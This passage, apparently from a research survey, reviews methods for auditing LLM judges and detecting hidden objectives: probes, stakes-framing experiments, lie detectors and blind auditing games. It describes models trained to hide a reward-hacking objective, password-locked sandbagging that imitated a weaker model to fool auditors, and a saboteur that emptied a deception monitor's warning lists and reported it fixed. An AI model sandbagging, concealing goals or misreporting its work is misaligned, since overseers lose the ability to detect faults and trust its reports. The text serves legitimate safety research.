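Earlier work was more encouraging. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that linear probes gave more accurate judgments than either the judge's written answers or its output probabilities. Mukherjee and Sitaram report that those probes also performed well when the domain changed, but note that the earlier study controlled for position and not for length. A probe that partly detects length would transfer well between datasets that reward the same length and poorly between others, which might explain some of the disagreement.

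For now, an auditor should test a probe on labelled examples from the judge's actual task before relying on it. This is feasible for ordinary grading but much harder for a hidden objective, because the auditor may have no labelled examples of it.

### Truth and the judge's belief

Even a probe that works well on the right task may not be reading what its labels describe. Suppose a judge assesses 1,000 answers and its own view is correct for 900 of them. A probe that reads the judge's view perfectly will match labels of correctness 90% of the time. It will look like a good detector of correct answers, but it will be wrong about the same 100 answers as the judge. Gulati and Wunder warn that their own probes might be reading the judge's view instead of correctness. A probe's match with the labels doesn't show which of the two it reads, because they usually agree.

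To separate correctness from the model's own judgement, a researcher needs cases where they conflict. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, collected wrong answers that a model endorsed and correct answers that it rejected, in mathematical reasoning and factual recall. A direction that tracks correctness should score the correct answers higher. When the model was confident, directions derived from correctness labels often scored the endorsed wrong answers higher. The pattern persisted when Lu controlled for the length of the text and the probability the model assigned to the answer.

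Whether this is bad news depends on what the probe is for. A developer who wants to catch grading errors needs a probe that tracks the truth, because one that tracks the judge's view will miss the errors the judge makes confidently. An auditor checking whether the judge knowingly misgrades needs a probe that tracks the judge's view, so Lu's result may look encouraging.

A judge that knowingly misgrades gives a verdict that differs from both the truth and its own view, so the auditor has to distinguish all three. In an honest model the view and the verdict match, so experiments on honest models can't show which of the two a probe would follow when they differ.

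On LLMBar, the judges' verdicts disagreed with the labels about half the time, so Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes were clearly not just repeating the verdict. But the information a probe can decode may not be the judge's view.

### Judges that write out their reasoning first

Where an auditor reads the activations also matters. Gulati and Wunder read them at the end of the prompt, just before the judge answered yes or no. For judges that write an explanation first, reading just before the verdict may be too late.

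*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) studied judges that check a claim against a set of evidence and can answer that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, conflicts, or is insufficient. On 150 claims whose evidence the dataset labels as conflicting, four recent judges picked one side in 21.3% to 48.0% of cases, even though the instructions explained at length when to answer "conflicting".

Xu then used the output probabilities of one model, gpt-oss-120b, to check whether "conflicting" had been a close second, and found that it had not. Across 279 responses, the lowest probability for the verdict that the judge printed was 0.99998. The judge wrongly picked a side in 57 cases, and "conflicting" was not among the 20 most likely tokens in any of them. The required format put the reasoning before the verdict. By the end of the reasoning, the judge had already written down its decision, and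 the verdict token only repeated it.

Xu measured output probabilities, not activations, so a probe at that position might still find traces of the rejected verdict. But the probe could also just be detecting the judge's written reasoning, which an auditor can read without a probe. Reading the activations at the end of the prompt avoids this problem, but a judge that does much of its reasoning in writing may not have reached an assessment by then. Auditing such a judge probably means tracking the activations through the explanation to find where the judge settles on a verdict.

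Xu's other experiments needed no access to internals. In a fresh conversation, Xu gave the judges the same claims and evidence and asked only whether the evidence pointed both ways. GPT-5.6 Terra reported the conflict in 29 of 44 cases where it had picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. When the evidence was one-sided and they had judged the claim correctly, they reported a conflict 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, respectively. The other two judges failed a validity check that Xu had set in advance, so their results don't count as evidence either way.

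This resembles the internal–output gap and has the same weakness. Xu points out that the judges' ability to recognise the conflict when asked about it does not establish that they had recognised it while producing the verdict.

### Why a gap is not evidence of concealment

A gap shows that a judge's activations contain recoverable information, but not that the judge hid it.

All 50 judges in Mukherjee and Sitaram's panel showed a gap on average between their internal signals and their verdicts, though nobody had trained them to hide anything or given them a reason to. An auditor who treated a gap as a sign of concealment would have flagged all of them, a false-alarm rate of 100% if none of them conceals its assessments.

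Ordinary faults also explain the size of the gap better than concealment does. The gap is large where length is misleading and close to zero on most benchmarks where length is uninformative. A judge that was hiding its assessments would have no obvious reason to do so mainly when the worse answer is longer. Biased attention heads, a length direction and a fragile output format can all produce a wrong verdict without the judge hiding anything.

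Finding no gap between a judge's internal signals and its verdict is no more conclusive than finding one. None of these experiments included a judge confirmed to misgrade knowingly, so they provide no estimate of how often a probe would miss one. To argue that a judge is concealing its assessment, an auditor would need evidence that something other than length or format causes the gap, such as a verdict that changes with the stakes while the internal assessment stays the same.

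## Experiments on whether a judge misgrades knowingly

Researchers can test whether a judge ever misgrades knowingly by giving it a reason to misgrade. They show it the same answer twice and change only the stated consequences of the verdict. If the verdict changes by more than chance would explain, the quality of the answer can't be the reason.

### Telling judges what will follow from a verdict

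In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues asked three judges to label 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe. The judges were Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each judge saw every response under four system prompts (standing instructions that come before the conversation), for 18,240 judgments in total. The neutral prompt described the judge only as a helpful assistant. The other three each added a consequence for the model under evaluation: retraining after low scores, permanent shutdown after low scores, or deployment to millions of users after high scores.

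The paper highlights its result for DeepSeek-R1 on 150 borderline responses, which presented harmful information as general knowledge. DeepSeek-R1 called 33.1% of them unsafe under the neutral prompt and 23.3% under the deployment prompt, a difference of about 15 responses. Under the shutdown prompt, the rate fell by only 2.3 percentage points. The paper also reports average drops of 2.2 to 3.5 points across two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard, but a simple average of its detailed results gives 0.3 to 2.6 points.

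As evidence that the leniency is systematic, the paper cites 58 of 72 comparisons in which the share of "unsafe" verdicts fell or stayed the same. The detailed results contain 56 such comparisons, and in ten of those nothing changed. Most of the drops come from one benchmark:

| Benchmark | "Unsafe" rate fell | No change | "Unsafe" rate rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| WildGuard | 16 | 7 | 13 |

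Of the 46 drops, 21 were on good answers and polite refusals, which are safe, so fewer "unsafe" verdicts there means fewer mistakes. The 72 comparisons are also not independent, because each neutral run serves as the baseline for three of them. A judge that happened to be strict in its neutral run will look lenient under all three other prompts.

A judge's verdicts can change by chance even at temperature zero, a setting meant to minimise randomness. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts at that setting. An identical second run moved the total score by about one point but changed the outcome on 21.2% of the prompts. A changed verdict on a single answer is therefore weak evidence that the judge reacted to the stakes. Gupta and colleagues did not include a second neutral run, and they ran DeepSeek-R1 at a temperature of 0.6, which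 makes its verdicts more random.

Their design also lacked a prompt that added harmless context of similar length. The three consequence prompts described the evaluation as part of a safety programme, an audit or a deployment decision, any of which might change a judge's standards. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) has a similar limitation. Judges saw the same answers with a random low score from a supposed earlier review, but according to the paper, the comparison also changed other metadata.

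### What the verdicts and the reasoning leave open

Borderline responses have no clearly right grade, so a drop in "unsafe" verdicts on them doesn't show that the judge gave a grade it considered wrong. Overtly harmful responses are a better test. On HarmBench, Qwen's "unsafe" rate for these fell from 96.0% to 92.0% under both the shutdown and deployment prompts, a drop of six responses out of 150. DeepSeek-V3's rate fell by about five points under two of the prompts and rose by 2.7 points under the shutdown prompt.

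Gupta and colleagues predicted that judges would become stricter when high scores led to deployment, since a mistake would then reach millions of people. The judges mostly became more lenient, and the researchers suggest that the judges had learned to avoid conflict and were not reasoning about consequences. However, a judge trying to help the model under evaluation would also be lenient under all three prompts, because a high score helps the model in each. A prompt saying that developers would retire any model that scored well could separate the two explanations. A judge trying to help the model should then become stricter, while one that softens whenever the stakes are high should stay lenient.

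The judge's written reasoning might have shown which explanation was right. Gupta and colleagues report that none of 4,560 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the consequences, and conclude that reading the reasoning can't reveal this bias. Their detailed results cover only about 3,460 of those judgments. They searched the traces for fixed phrases such as "decommission" and "millions of users", so they would have missed a remark like "this could get the model taken offline".

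The list of phrases also included "consequence" and "production". It would be surprising if a judge reviewed thousands of responses, many of them about dangerous activities, without using either word. The search may not have worked as intended, which could be checked quickly by running it on traces known to contain the phrases. Even if the result is right, the judge may not have been hiding anything, since a prompt can affect a verdict without the judge reasoning about it.

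Gupta and colleagues used the judges through a commercial interface that did not provide output probabilities, and they did not read any activations. They could therefore detect a change in the verdict but could not tell whether the judge's assessment changed with it.

### Reading one probe under two framings

Suppose an auditor gives a judge the shirt question twice, once with a neutral prompt that doesn't mention consequences and once with a stakes prompt that says developers will shut down the model that wrote answer B if B loses. The judge picks A under the neutral prompt and B under the stakes prompt. In both runs, the auditor reads the judge's activations with a probe for which answer is better.

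If the probe still scores A higher under the stakes prompt, the judge's assessment seems to have stayed the same while its verdict changed, which suggests that it misgraded knowingly. If the probe now scores B higher, the prompt seems to have changed the assessment itself, and the judge may be reporting its new view honestly.

The numbers in this example are invented. Judges X and Y each compare 100 pairs in which A is correct, and every verdict that changes under the stakes prompt changes from A to B.

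| Invented results | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts for A, neutral prompt | 90 | 90 |
| Verdicts for A, stakes prompt | 70 | 70 |
| Verdicts that change when the neutral prompt is repeated | 3 | 3 |
| Probe's average probability for A on the 20 changed pairs, neutral prompt | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| The same average, stakes prompt | 0.85 | 0.30 |

The two judges' verdicts look the same, and the repeated run shows that chance explains only a few of the changes. Only the probe distinguishes the judges, and its results suggest that X misgrades knowingly while Y's perception has changed.

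This conclusion assumes that the probe tracks the judge's assessment of the answers. A probe that had only learned to detect the shorter answer would produce X's steady readings for any judge, because the answers are the same length under both prompts. The auditor can check for this by keeping both answers and changing the question to what a 40-dollar shirt costs after a 20% increase. The correct answer is then 48, so a probe that tracks the judge's assessment should switch to B, while a length probe will stay with A.

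The probe also has to follow the judge's view when that view is mistaken. The auditor can test this on pairs that the judge gets wrong under the neutral prompt, where it has no obvious reason to misgrade knowingly. The stakes prompt changes the activations, so a probe that works under the neutral prompt may give meaningless readings under the stakes prompt. The auditor can check this by threatening the model that wrote the correct answer. The judge then has no reason to favour the wrong answer, and the probe should be about as accurate as it was under the neutral prompt.

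Even if the probe's reading stayed steady, one innocent explanation would remain, that the judge took the stakes prompt as an instruction to be lenient. This is more plausible for borderline safety content than for arithmetic, so it makes sense to use questions with one right answer. A steady reading also wouldn't show that the judge used the information the probe recovered.

Nobody seems to have published this experiment on a judge. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) comes fairly close. It found that activations from before the verdict predict which verdicts will change when the two answers swap places. The result held for four judges, and probes developed on JudgeBench also worked on MT-Bench without adjustment. But a judge that can barely choose between two answers is likely to flip, so a probe could predict flips by detecting indecision rather than an assessment that the verdict contradicts.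 The paper claims only to have found a predictive signal.

The closest comparable experiment outside judging is in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had three chat models answer factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. They tested whether eight existing truth and deception probes would still flag the false answers. Many probes did not, especially when the true and false answers followed the same role prompt, so the probes could not rely on differences between prompts.

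Three tests checked what the probes were detecting by using cases where truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one, a model has to add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets and a wrong answer in square ones, so a probe that detects whether the model followed instructions will score the wrong answer higher. The other two tests use conflicts between truth and how likely the model was to produce the answer, and between truth and what the model's assigned character believes. Each of the eight probes failed at least one test.

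A stakes prompt could easily change the same things in a judge. If it makes a "safe" verdict more likely or makes leniency look like obedience, the probe's reading may change even though the judge's assessment has not. The auditor would then conclude that the prompt had altered the judge's perception, when the judge was in fact knowingly misgrading. Better training data may help. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new linear probe on simple facts, including correct answers that broke an instruction, and it passed all three tests.

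### Probes trained to detect deception

Other researchers train probes to detect deception directly. If such a probe worked on judges, an auditor could apply it to a single verdict without comparing two prompts. The basic version is a logistic regression, which *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) writes as:

P(deceptive | h) = σ(wᵀh + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w holds one learned weight per activation, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. To learn w and b, researchers need examples they have already labelled honest or deceptive.

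In 2024, Anthropic built probes from simple contrasts, such as a model answering "yes" or "no" when asked if it was doing something dangerous. The probes worked well at detecting when several models with planted backdoors would behave badly. Anthropic attributed this to a prominent signal in the models' activations for whether the prompt would trigger bad behaviour, but left open whether deception that arose naturally would produce such a signal.

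*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reported that a probe detected at least 96% of deceptive answers with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) describe the probe and their attempt to reproduce this result in *Did you lie?*. The probe was trained on true and false statements of fact, paired with instructions to be honest or deceptive. An answer's score is the average of the probe's scores on its tokens, and the threshold is meant to flag only 1% of ordinary answers. The released code had calculated that threshold from individual tokens instead of whole answers. After Cooney and colleagues corrected this, detection on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

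The same probe did much worse on models that researchers had trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute fine-tuned 13 models that each hid something, such as the fact that it made mistakes in maths on purpose. They compared that probe with two other detectors. The Did-You-Lie probe uses activations recorded while the model answers a follow-up question about whether it lied. The unrelated-questions detector looks for patterns in the model's output probabilities on 50 yes-or-no questions about other things. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies that a detector flags and the share of honest statements that it passes, so guessing gives 0.5.

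| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

With an AUROC of 0.75, the Goldowsky-Dill probe still tended to score lies higher than honest statements, but most lies no longer reached its threshold. If its false-alarm rate stayed at 1%, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean that it caught only 5% of lies. If a statement had a 10% chance of being a lie and the probe did not flag it, that chance would fall to 9.6%.

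Fine-tuning was not the only cause of the drop. The Goldowsky-Dill probe was also at chance when Cooney and colleagues prompted an ordinary model to hide what it knew about the user's gender. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so fine-tuning probably did cause its decline on the trained models. Across 31 models, detection of prompted lies improved with model capability. Nobody has shown the same trend for trained lies, which are more relevant to an auditor looking for a hidden objective in a judge.

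Simpler methods have often matched or beaten probes. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, tested Anthropic's Claude models in five settings without using labelled examples from those settings. Asking the model whether its statement was true gave an average AUROC of 0.82. The best method, asking a version fine-tuned for honesty, reached 0.88. Truth probes did worse than simple prompting. Cooney and colleagues report that *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025), which covers prompted and trained lies, found that existing detectors performed close to chance in many of its settings.

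More varied training data helps with some of these failures. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found that probes with an AUROC above 0.96 on standard tests became unreliable when the writing style changed, and that training on several styles brought the average AUROC back to about 0.98 on styles the probes had not seen. Detectors seem to have more trouble with a new reason for lying than with a new style. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) tested whole models fine-tuned as detectors, which have far more capacity than probes. Fine-tuning raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training but only to 0.70 to 0.75 on other types, and training on more datasets did not improve this.

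### Why examples of real lying are hard to label

A false statement is easy to find, but it is a lie only if the model believes otherwise. Researchers usually infer the belief by asking the model the same question without any pressure to lie. In one of Wang and colleagues' settings, Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered multiple-choice questions correctly when they were neutral and incorrectly when the user seemed to intend harm. The researchers counted the incorrect answers as lies. This is the paired-framing design without the probe, and it has the same ambiguity, because the change in prompt may have changed what the model believed.

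Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then had great difficulty getting it to say otherwise. When they told it to pretend to be Qwen, the effect was much weaker. They conclude that the plain statement probably changed the model's belief about its own identity, so a lie detector that did not flag the model's claim to be Qwen might be right. In a role-play, the model may instead treat the whole exchange as fiction, and then it is unclear whether a false statement counts as a lie.

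A model can also make a false statement by reflex. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that a developer trained to assess loan applications, which makes it a kind of judge. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured groups more critically, which the monitor didn't detect. It might have planned to hide its reasons, or it might have learned to write harsher summaries for some nationalities without representing why. The summaries would read the same in either case, but Smith and colleagues think the reflex is more likely in such a narrow task.

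If the labels are wrong, a probe may score highly by detecting something other than its intended target. *Rift* (2026) reports a probe that was trained on lies about history and then perfectly separated lies from honest answers about geography and science. But every lie came from a prompt that began by inviting the model to play a fiction game, while every honest answer came from a short, direct question. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the game rather than the lies.

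Checks of existing labels have found many doubtful ones. Cooney and colleagues used a model to review one part of *Liars' Bench*, and it disagreed with 34% of the labels for lies and 13% of those for honest answers. Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their own labels and changed about a quarter of them. Many of the changed labels were for cases where a model had switched its answer to agree with the user, and random variation could explain a lot of those switches. A judge's verdicts also vary between runs, so a set of "knowing" misgrades collected by comparing two prompts would probably include many that were due to chance.

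Cooney and colleagues tried to solve the problem by training models whose hidden beliefs show up elsewhere in their behavior. One model hides a belief that the user is a woman, but it states the belief in its private reasoning and uses feminine endings in its French translations. In new situations of this kind, their two versions based on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the trained belief 78% of the time on average. An earlier model from another group, trained to hold the same belief, still assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

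As they point out, researchers using their approach can only include lies that some method can already detect, which is also true of other model organisms. A language model that read the private reasoning was best at detecting their trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but they had selected the models partly because that reasoning stated what the model believed. A judge whose private reasoning never mentions the misgrading would be harder to catch that way and harder to include in the test.

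Researchers can also study falsehoods that nobody planted for an experiment. Marks and Nanda (2026) and their co-authors studied Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor political topics. Qwen3 models often make false statements about the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they have the knowledge. A comparable judge would usually pass a particular kind of wrong answer but occasionally explain correctly why it is wrong. Those explanations would be evidence that the judge can recognise the error, but an auditor would still have to show that it did so in the cases it passed.

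## Blind auditing games with human teams

In an auditing game, a red team trains a fault into a model, and a blue team investigates the model without knowing what the red team did. Researchers then check the blue team's conclusions against the actual fault.

In the probing experiments, researchers chose what to look for and usually had labelled examples of it. A blue team has to work out what to look for, decide which conflicting clues to believe, and finish on time. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) lists searching the training data for the source of a suspicious behaviour as a third approach, alongside black-box and white-box methods.

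### A model that exploits reward models

In 2025, Anthropic had four teams investigate a chat model with a hidden objective. A red team had trained the model on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to health advice that recommends seeing a doctor. The red team then trained the model to exploit these errors and to hide that it was doing so.

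A team could easily notice that the model put chocolate in strange places and recommended films for no apparent reason, and still not see that the two habits had the same cause. To win, the team had to identify the objective behind them.

Sheshadri and colleagues report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams succeeded. Access to training data seems to have made the difference. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, attributes the successes largely to samples of the training data and notes that the team without them failed. Four teams are too few to establish this. If one team was bound to fail for an unrelated reason, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without the samples. But the explanation is plausible, because the invented documents spelled out the errors, and a team that found one of these documents would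 have had most of the answer.

Interpretability's contribution is harder to isolate. One audit in the game used a sparse autoencoder, but Anthropic had trained it on the same invented documents, which probably helped it learn features for the planted errors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that interpretability tools and training-data search were both key to winning when AI agents later played the game.

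An auditor of a real judge may not get this much help from the training data. If a judge has learned from thousands of slightly skewed labels to favour one company, no document describes the preference. The auditor would have to find it as a statistical pattern in the labels.

### The replication and its better-kept secret

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, and released it with its training data. They trained it in three stages:

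1. The model learned to predict the invented documents.
2. The researchers sampled several answers to each prompt, counted how many of the supposed errors each answer exploited, and trained the model to prefer answers with high counts.
3. Claude interrogated the model in many different ways, and the researchers trained the model to prefer replies that concealed the objective over replies that confessed it.

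The researchers left five of the errors out of the second stage, but the model still exploited those five more often afterwards. This suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits. Another test gave weaker support. The prompt included a news article that attributed a new preference either to reward models or to someone else, such as a mathematician. If the model aims to please reward models, the attribution should matter. It made little difference in the Llama version, but in Anthropic's original model the difference grew by 11 percentage points over training.

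The Llama version was less likely to reveal the secret. Two indirect methods had sometimes worked on the original. When the auditor had the model write the user's next message, 1.2% of samples revealed something about reward-model errors. When the model continued a third-person description of an assistant's strange behaviour, 11.4% of samples revealed something about them.

These rates are low, but an auditor may need only one good lead. If the samples are independent, 100 attempts at 1.2% give about a 70% chance of at least one lead, and 20 attempts at 11.4% give about a 91% chance. In the Llama version, both rates fell to nearly zero after the third stage, as did confessions under direct interrogation, even when the interrogator already knew the secret. The two models had the same planted objective, so the success of black-box questioning can depend heavily on how well the concealment training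 worked.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) uses the Llama version as a benchmark and states that standard techniques detect the model's objective 0% of the time. Less standard techniques have done better. *Diff Mining* (2026) compared output probabilities and recovered several of the planted errors, as well as their shared subject, AI reward models.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tried a ready-made sparse autoencoder that had not been trained on the invented documents. They looked at the 20 features most active across their training prompts and found one that was active wherever the model exploited an error, whether by recommending a film or adding needless decimal places. It was also active on the invented documents. But in ordinary Llama it was active mainly on technical and scientific text, so a label based on its usual behaviour would have looked harmless. The researchers could recognise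 its importance because they knew the list of errors. They did not run a new game, and they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a blue team.

### Five models, some of them underperforming

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a harder game at the UK AI Security Institute with the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. Sandbagging means concealing an ability, for example by deliberately doing badly on a test. The red team built five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password, either a particular string or a format. The password made it possible to prove the sandbagging, because a sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with it on at least one task.

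The other three models were benign, and the rules limited how far their scores could fall below those of the models they came from. They served as decoys, which a game needs to measure false alarms. The red team also trained harmless but odd habits into two of the decoys and one of the sandbagging models, so that an odd habit alone did not show whether a model was sandbagging.

The blue team had three to four members and a small reference model that it knew to be benign. In phase one, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply deception probes. In phase two, it had another 80 person-hours and could also fine-tune the models. The team did not learn its phase-one results between the phases. To win, it had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to each sandbagging model and at most 50% to each benign model, with evidence the referee could follow.

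| Model | What the red team had made | Blue team's probability, phase one | Blue team's probability, phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags only on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, with odd habits | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign copy of the reference model | 95% | 95% |

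The team classified one of the five models correctly in phase one and two in phase two. Taylor and colleagues call this worse than chance, but five models are too few to tell. Someone who flipped a coin for each model would get two or fewer right half the time, and one or fewer right 19% of the time. The team's probabilities are also probably exaggerated, because it could not win without going above 90%.

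Even the team's correct verdict on Oak in phase one rested partly on the wrong evidence. Oak was sandbagging on the hacking exercises, and the team put the probability of that at 75%, but it was most suspicious of Oak's results on a set of reasoning problems, where Oak was not sandbagging.

Cedar escaped detection because the red team had trained it to imitate a much smaller model, so it made the kind of mistakes a weak model makes. In one problem, it had to count the musical instruments in a list that included five trombones. It gave the correct answer, 11, when it had the password and 8 when it didn't, which looks like an ordinary mistake. The blue team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts and wrote in its report that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

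Yew was the reference model with extra layers that made it look larger without changing what it did. The blue team could compare Yew with the reference model, which behaved identically, and still put the probability that Yew was sandbagging at 95%. The team expected a larger model to be more capable, so it took Yew's ordinary weaknesses, such as repeating a command that had already failed, as signs of sandbagging. An auditor who is sure that a leading judge can work out a 20% discount might likewise mistake a wrong verdict on the shirt question for sandbagging.

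Automated transcript readers had the same trouble with Baobab. One reported that Baobab's 49.9% accuracy was suspiciously close to half and might have been chosen to avoid attention.

### What the team saw inside the models

The deception probes correctly flagged Cedar. Their scores were clearly higher on Cedar than on the reference model across many tasks, and no other model showed such a consistent increase. After the game, the researchers confirmed that Cedar's scores fell when they supplied the password. The difference remained when they controlled for whether Cedar's answers were correct, so the probes were not only detecting wrong answers. The exception was tic-tac-toe, where the scores tended to be higher when Cedar played well than when it blundered.

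These probes were of the same general type as the Goldowsky-Dill probe, which missed most trained lies in Cooney and colleagues' tests. The difference in results may come partly from how the auditors interpreted the scores. Cooney and colleagues applied a fixed threshold, while the blue team compared each model's scores with a baseline and with the reference model.

The probes also raised false alarms. Behaviours that the red team added to Baobab and Oak disrupted the readings, and the blue team could see this but had no clean way to correct for it. Maple's scores looked high because the team had used a small set of ordinary conversations as its baseline. The effect disappeared with a larger and more varied set.

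On Oak, the probes failed altogether, scoring it no higher when it was sandbagging than when it had the password. The team could tell something was wrong because it had also instructed each model to underperform and checked whether the probe's score rose, and on Oak it didn't. An auditor could run the same check on a judge by instructing it to misgrade, and reject any probe whose score didn't rise. A probe that passed might still miss misgrading that the judge wasn't instructed to do.

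According to Taylor and colleagues, relying on the probes would have improved the team's predictions somewhat. But during the game, the team could not tell this one convincing signal from several misleading ones. It trusted its prompting experiments more, and these misled it because benign models often improved as much as sandbagging ones when the prompt changed, sometimes in response to text unrelated to the task.

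Nobody used sparse autoencoders until the game was over and the researchers knew which models were faulty. They then applied ready-made ones to Cedar and Oak and found prominent features for programming errors, hedging and refusal. A blue team might have taken these as weak evidence of sandbagging. But on the same tests, the most active feature in the original Llama model concerned refusing unethical requests, although that model was not sandbagging and had refused nothing. Taylor and colleagues remained divided on whether the autoencoders would have helped. They did not analyse any of the three decoys this way, so there is little evidence of how many false alarms the method would have raised.

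### Fine-tuning as a test for hidden ability

In phase two, the blue team fine-tuned every model except Yew, which it had no time to train. Each time, the team trained the model on a single correct solution to a task and measured how much its score on that task improved. The team reasoned that a model which already has an ability should recover it quickly. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the team became confident that Cedar was sandbagging.

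Oak went undetected in this phase because the team ran out of time to train it on the hacking exercises. Training it on other tasks did not change its hacking score, which reassured the team. The researchers later found that training on a single hacking solution would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. A judge that misgrades only one company's answers would be more like Oak than Cedar, and an auditor would have to fine-tune it on examples involving that company to see an effect.

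Benign models also improved. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, so the team continued to suspect it. The reference model gained 10 points on one group of reasoning problems. This problem could be severe for judges. Light fine-tuning made Mukherjee and Sitaram's judges much more accurate, although nobody had trained them to hide anything, so an auditor who treated a large gain as a sign of sandbagging would have wrongly suspected them.

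Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, since training on one correct solution restored full performance in both faulty models. A developer who only wants a better judge could therefore fine-tune the model on correct grades without first finding out whether it had been misgrading knowingly. However, they warn that password-locked models may be easier to repair than models that underperform for reasons of their own, and that a model could behave well during training and underperform again afterwards.

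### Saboteurs with nothing to hide

Anthropic uses Claude models to write research code, monitor AI agents and assess the alignment of new models, so a model that sabotaged this work could make its successors less safe. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the company's usual audit would detect such a model. They trained three saboteurs, without training any of them to evade the audit, and included two benign models.

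Anthropic's automated tool Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts. Samuel Bowman, who plays a similar role in the company's real audits, then had two hours to decide which of five models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, giving each saboteur a probability above 97% of being one and each benign model a probability below 50%. A guesser would classify all five correctly once in 32 attempts, or once in 10 if he knew that there were three saboteurs. The transcripts are stronger evidence than the score. In one of them, a saboteur had to repair a crashing program that monitored AI outputs for deception. It replaced the program's lists of warning signs with empty lists and reported that the program was fixed.

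On its own, the automated tool exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual transcripts almost always mentioned the sabotage, but the evidence was lost when the tool combined thousands of summaries. Suppose 20 of 2,000 transcripts score 10 for misbehaviour and the rest score 2. The average is 2.08, which is hard to distinguish from the 2.00 of a model with no sabotage. Bowman found most of the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

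The saboteurs were harder to identify because the benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. If the benign models had behaved as well as the released Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs. An auditor who reviews judges by their average scores could similarly miss rare but blatant misgrading.

### Why the results differ so much

| | Hidden-objective game | Sandbagging game | Saboteur game |
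|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty models | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Benign models | None | 3 | 2 |
| Concealment | Trained not to confess | Trained to imitate a weaker model | No training to conceal |
| Planted decoy behaviours | None | In two benign models and one faulty one | None, but the benign models sometimes misbehaved |
| Auditors | Four teams | One team | One researcher with an automated tool |
| Access | Training data for the successful teams | Weights, but no training data | Transcripts, including the models' private reasoning |
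| Result | Three teams found the objective | 1 of 5 models correct, then 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 models correct |

Concealment, decoys and access all changed between games, so comparing their results can't show how much each mattered. A practice round that Taylor and colleagues ran before their main game is slightly more informative. It used the same kind of fault as the main game, but its three benign models were unmodified. In 40 person-hours, the blue team caught one of two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms. In the main game, where the decoys were odder and the concealment was better, the team flagged every benign model.

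The practice round also showed that the way a sandbagging model is trained affects how easily it is caught. The researchers had built one such model by instructing a model to make mistakes and then training on the results. Some of those mistakes were obviously deliberate, such as subtracting 1 from a number for no reason, and the model was much easier to catch than one that imitated a weaker model. Treutlein and colleagues similarly trained their saboteurs on the answers of a model instructed to sabotage. As they acknowledge, their perfect score may therefore be weak evidence about saboteurs whose mistakes all look honest.

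The hidden-objective game contained no benign model, so it could not measure false alarms. A blue team that always reported a fault would always have been right that one existed. But naming the objective was much harder than answering yes or no, and a team was unlikely to do it by luck.

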